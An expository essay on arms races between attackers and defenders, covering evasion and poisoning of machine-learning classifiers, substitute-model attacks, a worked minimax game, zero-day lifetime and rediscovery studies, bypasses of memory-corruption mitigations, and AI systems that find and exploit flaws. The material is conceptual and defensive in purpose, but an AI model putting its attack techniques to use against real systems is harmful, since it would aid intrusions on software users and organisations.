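# Arms races between attackers and defenders in machine learning and cyber defence

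## Attackers, defenders and the advantage of moving second

People who protect software, networks and machine learning systems face opponents who study the defences and adapt to get past them. Email spam is a small-scale example. Early filters scored the text of a message by counting words common in spam and rare in ordinary mail. Spammers responded by misspelling those words and adding innocent ones, and in 2005 they began putting the whole advertisement in an attached picture, which text filters could not process. Filter builders then extracted the text from the pictures and stored fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers added random noise to the pictures to evade both measures, and the builders moved on to classifiers that use visual features of the image. Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of attacks on machine learning, *Wild Patterns*, recounts this exchange and reports that image spam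 has since declined, though spammers kept inventing other tricks.

Researchers call such a sequence of attacks and defences, in which each side responds to the other's last move, an arms race. It violates an assumption behind most machine learning, that the inputs a system receives after release come from the same source as its training examples. Spammers choose inputs that the filter handles badly, so a filter's score on last year's spam is a poor guide to its score on next year's.

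### Threat models and access

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. One attacker of a spam filter may want to get a single message through, another may want the filter to make so many mistakes that its users switch it off, and a third may want to extract private information about the people whose mail was in the training data. Some attackers can alter only the messages they send, while others can also corrupt the data from which the filter learns, which is called poisoning. The alterations are usually limited too. For example, the author of a malicious program can change it only in ways that still let it do its damage.

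Researchers argue more about the attacker's knowledge than about any other part of the threat model. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four items: the training data, the features (the measured properties of an input that the system uses to make its decision), the learning algorithm, and the parameters that training produced. An attacker with white-box access has all four and can inspect the model's internals. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and see the answers. Many cases fall between these two, such as when the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters.

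An attacker with black-box access still knows something about the model. Anyone attacking an image recogniser knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess fairly well what sort of pictures it was trained on. How much more the attacker learns depends on what the model returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who receive the model's numerical scores from those who receive only its final output. Scores are very useful because they show whether a failed attempt came close.

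### Kerckhoffs's principle and the informed attacker

The usual rule for how much knowledge a tester should grant the attacker comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, the linguist Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second is that the system must not need secrecy, so the enemy can get hold of it without harm to its users. By the system he meant its material part, the tables, code books and machines. The key stays secret, and the third requirement is that the correspondents must be able to memorise it and change it at will.

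His reasons were practical. Commanders spread over a theatre of war cannot agree on a new system whenever they like. If many people hold the apparatus, the enemy may also capture it in any engagement where one of them takes part, even if nobody commits treason.

A commercial spam filter is more exposed than a code book, since attackers can buy a copy or open an account and send it test messages. Hiding the parameters gives limited protection, because an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, build attacks against it and then try them on the target. Biggio and Roli describe how such attacks also work on the real target with high probability, and how substitutes defeated defences that relied on hiding the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the model's output most. A learned model has no obvious equivalent of Kerckhoffs's key. The parameters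 come closest, but if a substitute trained on similar data makes many of the same mistakes, retraining to get new parameters arguably achieves less than changing a cipher key.

Testers therefore use the informed attacker as their standard. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but says the main reason to study them is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for the same standard and extend it to computing power. They treat an attacker with a cluster of graphics processors and a day to spare as ordinary, and argue that a defence such an attacker can break lacks the kind of hardness on which cryptography relies.

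Few real attackers may know as much as a white-box test assumes, and NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind. A system that fails a white-box test may therefore survive for years in use if nobody with the necessary knowledge attacks it. But a system that has passed only black-box tests may have passed because the testers knew too little about it, and its owner cannot know how long real attackers will lack the same knowledge.

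A static evaluation tests a defence against a fixed set of attacks made without knowledge of it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box setting, but an attacker's level of access doesn't determine whether the attack is adaptive. A tester with full access may run only a stock attack program, while an attacker who can only send queries may patiently adapt to the answers. Nasr and colleagues particularly criticise researchers who run a general-purpose attack algorithm unmodified, with a small computing budget, and report that the defence held. Biggio and Roli had earlier made the underlying point that resistance to an attack not aimed at the system gives no meaningful information about its resistance to stronger, targeted attacks.

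### The reactive and the proactive race

Biggio and Roli distinguish two forms of the race. In the reactive form, the attacker analyses the system and devises an attack, then the designer analyses that attack and develops a countermeasure, for instance by retraining the classifier or adding new features. The spam history above followed this pattern, as does most software patching. In the proactive form, before releasing the system, the designer models a likely attacker, simulates the attack, measures the damage, builds a countermeasure if the damage warrants one, and repeats the process.

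Defenders who react to attacks can collect new ones with honeypots (deliberately vulnerable services), retrain often on what they collect, and have experts check the system's decisions. Biggio and Roli acknowledge that in some applications this may be more convenient and effective than preparing only for attacks that might come. That seems right for spam, where a message that slips through wastes a few seconds of the reader's time and gives the filter a new example. It seems much less suitable where the first successful attack does lasting harm, since a purely reactive defender learns of a new attack only after somebody has used it.

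The proactive race has a different weakness, because designers can simulate only the attacks they think of. NIST asks researchers who propose a protection to try to break it themselves, but acknowledges that this is difficult and slow, and that many new protections therefore look very strong and then quickly fail against attacks their inventors did not foresee. Simulating the race can shorten the real one, but the next attacker may still use an attack the designer did not model.

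### The defender's problem as a formula

In either form of the race the defender wants the system whose worst case is least bad. As a formula, the aim is to find

$$\min_{d \in D} \; \max_{a \in T} \; S(d, a)$$

Here *d* is one defence from *D*, the set the defender could deploy, and *a* is one attack from *T*, the set the threat model permits. *S*(*d*, *a*) is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which *a* reaches its goal against *d*. For each defence, the maximum is the success rate of the attack that does best against it, which is the attack an adaptive attacker looks for. The minimum is then the rate for the defence where this maximum is lowest.

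The set *D* must contain only defences that are practical to use and still do their ordinary work. A filter that deletes all mail reduces every spammer's success rate to zero, but nobody would install it. Enlarging *T* can never lower the maximum, so a claim of robustness holds only for the threat model behind it. A static evaluation replaces *T* with a short list of attacks drawn up before the defence existed. Even an adaptive test covers only the attacks that the testers found, so the true maximum may be higher than the reported figure but, apart from measurement error, cannot be lower.

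Machine learning researchers solve versions of this problem directly. One approach, which Biggio and Roli call robust optimisation, has two steps. The inner step alters the training inputs, within a fixed bound, to maximise the model's error, and the outer step adjusts the model to minimise that error. Adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks generated against it as it learns, follows the same scheme.

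Other researchers have borrowed more from game theory. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other replies, as in the formula. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Researchers have proved that some of these games have exactly one equilibrium, assuming that each player knows everything about the other and about the game. Biggio and Roli doubt how widely these results apply, because real attackers have not agreed to any rules and may have different goals from those the model assumes. They also point to the amount of computation needed to find such solutions on large data sets. The small game that follows is open to the same doubts, but every step is visible.

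### Two defences and two attacks

Suppose a defender can choose between defences A and B, and an attacker between attacks 1 and 2. The figures below are invented and show the share of attacks that succeed.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 90% |
| Defence B | 80% | 10% |

If the defender commits first, the attacker sees the choice and replies. Against defence A, the attacker uses attack 2 and succeeds 90% of the time; against defence B, it uses attack 1 and succeeds 80% of the time. The defender does best to choose B, and 80% is the lowest rate it can guarantee. If the attacker commits first, the defender answers attack 1 with defence A, and the attack succeeds 5% of the time. It answers attack 2 with defence B, and the attack succeeds 10% of the time. The attacker therefore chooses attack 2 and gets 10%. The players and the table are the same in both cases, so the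 70-percentage-point difference in the attacker's success rate comes entirely from the order of moves.

Moving second never hurts in a game of this kind, because the second player can always ignore the first player's move. In practice, a defender usually has to move first, releasing a product that attackers can then study at leisure.

If the two sides keep taking turns, they cycle through the same choices. The defender deploys A, the attacker answers with attack 2, the defender switches to B, the attacker switches to attack 1, and the defender returns to A. After these four switches, both sides are back where they began. Each switch is a best response, meaning the reply that does best against the opponent's current choice, so it looks like progress to the side that makes it. Self-play, which trains an agent against itself or against opponents that are learning at the same time, can produce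 the same kind of cycle.

The defender can get out of the circle by choosing between A and B at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability of using A. Attack 1 then succeeds with probability 0.05*p* + 0.80(1 − *p*), and attack 2 with probability 0.90*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*). Raising *p* lowers the first probability and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal. That happens at *p* = 0.70/1.55, or about 45% A and 55% B, and either attack then succeeds about 46% of the time. The attacker can also use a mixed strategy. If it chooses at random, using attack 1 about 52% of the time and attack 2 otherwise, it succeeds about 46% of the time against either defence. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so about 46% is the equilibrium value of the game.

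The mixture also satisfies Kerckhoffs's requirement, because the defender can publish the two defences and the probability of using each. Only the outcome of each draw has to stay secret until the attacker has committed to an attack, and a new draw takes little effort.

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker tries only once. If the defender makes a new random draw for each try and the tries are independent, the chance that the defence holds three times in a row is 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54, or about 16%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 84% of the time. More generally, a randomised defence that holds against an input with probability *r* holds *N* times in a row with probability *r* to the power *N*, which shrinks as *N* grows. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor,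 after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. A deterministic classifier always returns the same answer to the same input, so resubmitting a failed input does not help the attacker.

Drawing once and keeping the result stops plain resubmission, but the attacker can still try one attack of each kind. At least one of the two succeeds in at least 90% of cases if the draw was A and in at least 80% if it was B, for an average of about 85%. Fresh draws would limit the attacker's success to about 71% after two tries. Limiting the number of tries helps the defender in both arrangements. Lucas and colleagues assume in their threat model that queries take few resources and carry no risk, while a single success is very valuable. The assumption of no risk fails if the defender can block an account after a few failures.

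Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent gains against a fixed strategy, compared with the equilibrium value of the game. In the same table, the best attack succeeds 90% of the time against a defender who always uses A, 44 points more than the equilibrium's 46%, so the exploitability of A is 44 points. For B it is 34. Against an even split between the two, attack 1 succeeds 42.5% of the time and attack 2 succeeds 50%, so the split is exploitable by about 4 points. The 45/55 mixture has zero exploitability, which means that no opponent can do better against it than the equilibrium value, but the attacker still succeeds in nearly half of all single tries. With two attacks, anyone can find the best reply by looking at the table. When there are too many attacks to list, somebody has to search for it, and a weak search makes a strategy look less exploitable than it is.

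## Zero-day vulnerabilities, patches and exploit mitigations

Software makers have to move first, and the programs they release contain many bugs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Some of these bugs are vulnerabilities, which weaken the program's security. Attackers can turn some vulnerabilities into exploits, which are working methods of producing an effect they want. Defenders respond with patches that remove individual flaws and mitigations that make whole classes of flaws harder to exploit.

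### One flaw from introduction to patch

The Windows flaw CVE-2010-2568 was a programming mistake in the handling of shortcut files that allowed an attacker's file to run automatically. Testing missed the mistake, Microsoft shipped it, and attackers wrote an exploit. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, traced the first malicious file that used the flaw to 13 February 2008. The flaw became public nearly two and a half years later, on 17 July 2010. By then, attackers had used it in Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme through four Microsoft zero-days, and in at least one other malicious program. A public exploit appeared the day after the disclosure.

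After a vulnerability is disclosed, anti-virus companies write signatures, which are patterns their products use to recognise the exploit. The vendor publishes a patch if it has not already done so. Some owners of affected machines install the patch within days, and some never do. Exposure ends only when every vulnerable machine has the patch. The order of events can vary, since a vendor sometimes learns of a flaw before any attacker does and gives it low priority.

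Turning a privately discovered flaw into a first attack takes a good deal of engineering. A proof of concept shows that the flaw works in one version of the program, while a finished exploit has to work reliably across many versions and configurations. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart studied needed a median of 22 days to produce a finished exploit, though one took 955. Some flaws can't be exploited at first because another bug crashes the program before the attacker can reach them. According to Ablon and Bogart, some developers have considered reporting such a blocking bug to the vendor so that a patch would remove it.

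### What attackers learn from a patch

A patch protects the machines that install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone with both the old and new versions of the program can compare them to find the instructions that changed. If the new version checks the length of an input before copying it, the old version probably copied it unchecked, and the attacker knows which few instructions to study. This comparison works even if the vendor keeps its announcement vague. A company that runs a program only on its own servers largely avoids the problem, because it distributes neither version.

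Once a patch is released, the flaw becomes an n-day, which is publicly known but still exploitable on machines that have not installed the patch. Those machines may be in more danger than before, because attackers who could never have found the flaw themselves can work it out by analysing the patch. Vendors cannot solve this by withholding patches, since somebody may already be exploiting the flaw.

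Owners often have reasons to delay patching. Bilge and Dumitras cite research in which a typical Windows user had to manage 14 update mechanisms, and other research in which more than 10% of security patches had bugs. Some flaws never get a patch. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw immortal if it is in a product that the vendor no longer maintains. They also describe flaws that programmers removed while revising code, without recognising them as security problems. The newest version then no longer has the flaw, but nobody has warned the people who still run an older one.

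### How long zero-day attacks ran unnoticed

Bilge and Dumitras developed a way to find past zero-day attacks using data from the anti-virus company Symantec. Since February 2008, Symantec had logged the program files, both harmless and malicious, that consenting customers downloaded on 11 million machines. Bilge and Dumitras started with publicly known flaws, identified the malicious files that exploited each one, and searched the logs for those files. If a file appeared in the logs before the flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

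They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had run for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The median was about eight months and the shortest was 19 days. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 machines each, and defenders have few chances to notice attacks on so few targets. The 312-day average may be too low, because the logs could not show attacks that began before February 2008. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, mostly because the exploit files differed from one copy to the next.

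Bilge and Dumitras found that after a zero-day vulnerability was disclosed, the number of attacks exploiting it rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. They counted downloads before disclosure and anti-virus detections after it, so the change of measure may explain some of the increase. The number of distinct malicious files also rose, by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that attackers repackaging the same exploit could account for all the new files, and think it more likely that other criminals built the proven exploits into their own programs.

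Disclosing a zero-day vulnerability helps some people and harms others. If an espionage group has been secretly using it to steal from a company, the company can now detect the attack and fix the vulnerability. But the owner of an unpatched home computer, whom the espionage group had ignored, becomes a target for other attackers.

### RAND's study of a private stockpile

Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied the question using data from the attackers' side. Through a research connection, they obtained the records of a group that finds flaws and develops exploits for them. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for nation-states, and nation-states use many of its products. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, excluding some 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

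Three analysts spent a week extracting details from the exploit code and its documentation. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching public databases, mailing lists and other sources for signs that an outsider had published it. If they found a match, they counted the exploit as dead from the date of publication. Only 127 of the exploits had dates complete enough to estimate their lifetimes.

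More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended on 1 March 2016. Averaging only the completed lives would therefore have given too low a figure, because the longest lives were the likeliest to be unfinished. Ablon and Bogart used the Kaplan-Meier method from medical statistics, which estimates the share of exploits that survive to age *t* as

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

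Here *t*ᵢ is an age at which at least one exploit died, *n*ᵢ is the number alive and under observation just before that age, and *d*ᵢ is the number that died at that age. An exploit that was four years old and alive when the data ended counts toward *n*ᵢ up to age four and then leaves the sample without counting as a death.

By this estimate, a quarter of exploits die within about 18 months and another quarter live longer than 9.5 years. The researchers estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a range of 5.4 to 8.8, by fitting a curve that assumes a constant risk of death. The range must reflect uncertainty about the average, since individual lives vary far more. If the risk were constant and the mean were 6.9 years, the first quarter of exploits would take two years to die instead of 18 months, so the risk seems to have been higher early on. The researchers found no clear link between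 a long life and the type of flaw, the platform or whether the source code was open, although with so few deaths they could easily have missed a real one.

They also measured the collision rate, the share of a stockpile that outsiders find and publish within a given time. In conference slides of the same title, Ablon describes the procedure. The holder adds new flaws to the stockpile during the year, checks at the end how many have become public, throws those out and starts again. The median over all the years was 5.7%. If that rate stayed constant, the share of a stockpile that others had found and published after three years would be

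$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^3 = 1 - 0.943^3 \approx 0.16$$

or about 16%. This is probably too low for flaws that somebody has actually held for three years. A constant 5.7% a year would imply a mean life of about 17 years, not 6.9, while a constant risk with a mean life of 6.9 years implies that about 35% die within three. The collision rate is a median over very uneven years, with a standard deviation (6.8 points) larger than the median itself, and the stockpile always includes recent finds that outsiders have had only a few months to discover. The lifetime estimate follows each exploit from its discovery.

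Both figures also leave out rediscoveries that are kept secret, such as those by a rival intelligence service, because Ablon and Bogart cannot observe them. They use public discoveries as a stand-in for what an adversary might find, and call that assumption weak.

### Higher rates in vendors' records

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured rediscovery in the bug records of four software projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently. They included only serious flaws, except for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where they also included medium-severity ones.

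| Software | Years | Flaws in sample | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The two studies' results differ most over short periods. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. RAND's figure for 90 days was 0.87%.

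Much of this comes from what each team sampled. BUSBY mostly held flaws it could exploit, and kept them secret. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to the vendor, whether or not they were easy to exploit. One of a flaw's two finders could be ClusterFuzz, Google's automated system for feeding junk data to Chrome until it crashes. Outside bug hunters run similar tools and tend to find the same shallow flaws, whereas Ablon and Bogart point out that researchers who analyse code by hand often find different ones. It is also easier to spot two reports of the same flaw in one vendor's database than to check a secret exploit against everything made public.

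Other features of the vendors' records also lower the rate. People have little reason to report a flaw that is already public, so the count largely stops when the patch comes out. The records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two teams that independently found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014. Less serious flaws may be rediscovered even more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug hunters, gave Herr and colleagues rates of 16.9% for its most severe category and 28.1% for the next.

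In July 2017, Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of the number of flaws held by the US National Security Agency (NSA). They suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) withdrew the claim in *What You See Is What You Get*, calling it at best a thought experiment. They also found that many of the Chrome duplicates came from ClusterFuzz repeatedly reporting the same flaw. The table gives the revised figures from October 2017.

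RAND's sample more closely resembles a stockpile of carefully chosen exploits, but the exploits in it that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. That figure is rough because it covers only about eight exploits, or 4% of the data. A shorter lifespan is plausible, though, because whoever sells a flaw still knows about it and may sell it again. The only direct evidence about a government's holdings comes from a leak of NSA tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Others had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that 20%, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock was leaked.

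### Mitigations against memory corruption

Patches remove flaws one at a time, and a vendor can patch only the flaws it knows about. Mitigations also work against flaws that defenders have not found. Their history is clearest for memory corruption, where a program writes to memory it should not touch. In the classic case, the buffer overflow, a program reserves space for a certain amount of input and then copies in more. The excess overwrites neighbouring data, which may include the address where the program will continue. Attackers used to place their own instructions in the input and overwrite that address so that the program jumped to those instructions.

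Defenders responded with non-executable memory. The processor does not run anything stored in areas marked as data, so instructions that an attacker injects as input no longer run. The overflow is still possible, and the attacker can still use it to change where the program goes next. Attackers therefore turned to code reuse, chaining together short pieces of the program's own code, which the processor has to run. This takes more skill than injecting instructions, and the attacker needs to know where each piece is in memory.

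Address randomisation loads code and data at unpredictable positions in memory so that attackers don't know where to find them. Each machine's layout acts as the key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because it must stay secret even if attackers know how the randomisation works. If the system picks one of 2ⁿ equally likely positions, a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 256 for *n* = 8 and about 1 in 268 million for *n* = 28. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, which an alert defender may notice. But if a service restarts automatically after each crash, a persistent attacker can keep guessing.

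Attackers responded by using information leaks, which are flaws that reveal some of a program's memory, to learn the layout. A single leaked address can be enough, because large blocks of code move together and the distances within each block stay the same. An attacker who once needed one flaw now often needs two, and has to use them in the right order.

Control-flow integrity limits where a program can jump, even if the attacker knows every address. The compiler lists the legitimate destinations for each indirect jump, and the program checks each one against that list as it runs. Ablon and Bogart mention a check of this kind in Windows 10 as an example of a mitigation that can stop previously working exploits. The protection depends on how restrictive the lists are, since an attacker may find enough useful code among the permitted destinations to build an exploit. An attacker can also leave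 the jumps alone and corrupt ordinary data, such as a variable that records whether a user is an administrator.

All of these mitigations make attacks harder but leave the flaws in place. Even the most decisive, non-executable memory, ended only one technique for exploiting overflows. Memory-safe languages remove the flaws themselves. The compiler or the running program enforces the limits of every block of memory and prevents the use of memory already released, so an attempted overflow produces a compile error or a controlled stop. The guarantee does not cover sections where the programmer has switched off the checks, or older libraries that the program calls. To adopt these languages, defenders have to rewrite large amounts of working code and may introduce new mistakes.

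BUSBY's records show that mitigations changed how the group attacked but did not stop it. According to Ablon, protections introduced around 2007 affected whether the group exploited buffer overflows on the stack, where a program keeps its return addresses, or on the heap, where it keeps longer-lived data. The records also include 67 logic flaws, such as missing permission checks, which neither memory protections nor memory-safe languages address.

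### Where the attackers went

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report the count by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of zero-days that attackers are known to have used before a patch was available.

| Exploited zero-days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In operating systems, desktop and mobile | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| In mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |
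| Attributed to financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The yearly total of exploited zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, which gives little sign that either side is winning. But the total counts flaws rather than attacks, and one can rise while the other falls. Several attacks on phones in 2025 needed a chain of three or more flaws, partly because vendors had blocked simpler routes. A successful mitigation can therefore increase the number of zero-days by forcing attackers to use more of them on each target. The total also excludes flaws used only in attacks that nobody detected.

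Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Google, which makes Chrome and so has a stake in the answer, takes this as a sign that browser hardening works, though Charrier and colleagues add that attackers have become better at hiding. The details of the attacks give some support to the hardening explanation. Browsers run the code of web pages in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a compromised page can reach. All the sandbox escapes from 2025 that Google analysed relied on components of a particular operating system or of the device's hardware, rather than on a general weakness in the sandbox.

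Business products accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, the highest number and share so far, up from 36 of 78 the year before. Security and networking products made up 21 of the 43. Fourteen of the year's zero-days affected edge devices, such as routers and security appliances, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Most edge devices cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers, so 14 is probably an undercount. Just over half of the zero-day attacks attributed to state espionage groups targeted edge devices and security appliances.

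Many of these products take less skill to attack. Charrier and colleagues found that missing input checks and incomplete authorisation were common flaws in security and networking equipment, and some of these flaws let an attacker run commands without corrupting memory. Memory corruption still accounted for roughly 35% of the year's zero-days and remained a leading route into browsers and operating system kernels. This pattern is consistent with attackers avoiding the strongest defences, although outsiders cannot see which attacks they tried and abandoned.

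Prices suggest that well-defended products have become more expensive to attack. Bilge and Dumitras reported in 2012 that a zero-day might fetch up to $250,000. In 2017, Herr and colleagues described brokers who advertised multi-million-dollar rewards for flaws in software such as Apple's iOS. Growing demand would also push prices up, so mitigations can explain only part of the increase. Higher prices also do not stop attackers who can pay them. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell spying tools, than to traditional state espionage groups. These vendors' customers do not need the skill to find a flaw or build an exploit.

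### Stockpiling against disclosure

A government that finds or buys a zero-day can keep it for espionage, police work or military operations, or it can tell the vendor, who will patch it for everyone. The United States decides through an interagency review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, listed questions that officials should ask, including how widely the affected software is used, how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and how likely somebody else is to find the flaw.

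The last of these is why rediscovery rates matter in the debate. Ablon and Bogart describe the choice between disclosing and retaining a flaw in terms of two rival stockpiles. If the adversary already has the flaw, disclosing it protects the government's own citizens and takes a weapon from both sides. If the adversary does not have it, only the government loses a weapon, while the adversary keeps its own secret flaws. The more the two stockpiles overlap, the stronger the case for disclosure over retention.

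Those who favour retaining flaws instead of disclosing them can argue from a low collision rate, meaning that two searchers seldom find the same flaw. If the rate is low because flaws are plentiful, patching one gives little protection because attackers have others. If it is low because flaws are very hard to find, nobody else is likely to find the retained flaw. The first argument is weakest for products with the best mitigations. If an attacker needs a chain of three rare flaws to get into a phone, patching any one of them can break the chain.

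Opponents of stockpiling answer that the harm may be severe even if its probability is low, since everyone who uses the software stays exposed while the government keeps the flaw secret, which can be a long time given a mean life of 6.9 years. Modest differences in the rediscovery rate also matter when there are many flaws. Herr and colleagues apply their rates to the 287 serious Android flaws recorded in 2016. A second party would find about 17 of them at a rate of 6% and about 63 at 21.9%. Herr told CyberScoop in 2017, before the correction, that if rediscovery was so common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more aggressively. In the revised paper, Herr and colleagues still call for a review of the disclosure rules, but say they cannot tell how their rates apply to an intelligence agency's stock.

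One compromise, also on Daniel's list, is to use a flaw briefly and then disclose it. This is less safe than a constant yearly rate of rediscovery would suggest. In RAND's data the risk seems to have been highest early on, and more than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, although later ones could not be observed once the vendors had patched the flaws. Both studies predate AI systems that search for flaws, and if many parties run similar systems over the same code, they may find the same flaws more often than human researchers did.

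A secret vulnerability can also be stolen or leaked without anyone rediscovering it. The WannaCry worm used a flaw that the NSA had held and the Shadow Brokers had leaked. An agency that estimates its risk from the collision rate alone leaves out theft, and neither RAND nor Herr and colleagues give a rate for theft.

In slides for a panel at the Black Hat security conference, Herr, Ablon and colleagues put the share of flaws disclosed under the US review since 2014 at more than 91%. Every flaw counts equally toward that percentage, so the government could reach it by disclosing many minor flaws and withholding the few that would do the most damage if others had them.

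## AI systems that find and exploit software flaws

Language models that read and write code can now do some of the skilled work of finding software flaws, building exploits and writing patches. Defenders can use the models to search a program for flaws before release, and attackers can use them to study its patches.

### How the search works

A typical system gives a language model the source code of a program and the tools to run it. The model reads the code and proposes a flaw, such as a function that relies on an unchecked length. It then writes an input that should trigger the flaw and tries it on a test copy of the program. If the copy crashes or returns data it should protect, the claim has some support. If nothing happens, the model revises or drops the claim. Another model, a conventional program or a person then repeats the test and judges whether the effect is a real security problem.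 This second check matters because models sometimes describe flaws that do not exist or exaggerate the severity of real ones.

CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU institutions, used publicly available models to build a system that finds and exploits software flaws, described in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Separate agents look for different kinds of flaw and record their findings in a shared store, so each can build on what the others have learned. The system also writes a patch for every confirmed flaw and can submit it to the program's developers. CERT-EU reports that the system consistently found exploitable flaws in production-grade applications, but does not say how many it found or how often it raised false alarms.

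Fuzzing, the older automated method, feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It is good at finding memory corruption, which often causes crashes. It is much worse at finding logic errors, where the program runs as written but the developer wrote the wrong thing. Suppose a website requires a second code for every login request except those labelled as internal, and outsiders can add the label themselves. A fuzzer that sent such a request would record an ordinary successful login. A model that reads the code can detect that the exception defeats the rule. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws the same contrast, but adds that models still have difficulty with the complicated authorisation rules of large companies.

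### What defenders have found

The clearest early measurement of how well AI systems find and patch software flaws came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of them, or 86%, and patched 43. The announcement gives the patch rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. These figures combine the results of all the systems, so no single system necessarily did as well.

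The organisers could score these results reliably because they knew where the planted flaws were. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, including one that the software's maintainers discovered and patched at about the same time. The teams supplied 11 patches for these flaws, all for programs in Java and none for C, the language in which memory corruption is most common.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be a demonstrated flaw, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found. That figure is so high partly because seven teams were searching the same code. Neither average includes the cost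 of building the systems. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to work on important open-source packages, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

Companies have published larger claims, which outsiders can check to very different degrees. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws and another, CodeMender, to write fixes. CERT-EU collected results for CodeMender and several other systems:

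| System | Reported result | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE's search system | All 12 flaws in OpenSSL's January 2026 security release | The OpenSSL project |
| XBOW | Nearly 1,060 reports, of which 130 confirmed and resolved | The owners of the software |
| Google's CodeMender | 72 security fixes contributed to open-source projects | The projects' maintainers |
| OpenAI's Aardvark | 92% of the known flaws in a set of test programs | OpenAI |
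| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Thousands of flaws of high or critical severity | Anthropic, until the fixes come out |

The OpenSSL result is the most persuasive because experts had already examined that code thoroughly and the project itself published the flaws. XBOW's 130 is a minimum, since some of its other reports may have been duplicates or still awaiting a decision. Aardvark's 92% comes from a test on known flaws, which a system may find more easily than flaws that everyone has missed.

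Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to release it publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, for defensive work only. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Firefox 147 browser. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two. The test counts successful attempts, so some of the 181 exploits may use the same flaw, and an attacker would normally also have to escape the browser's sandbox to control the computer. Even so, the difference between the two models is hard to attribute to chance, and it helps explain why a developer might want defenders to have the model first.

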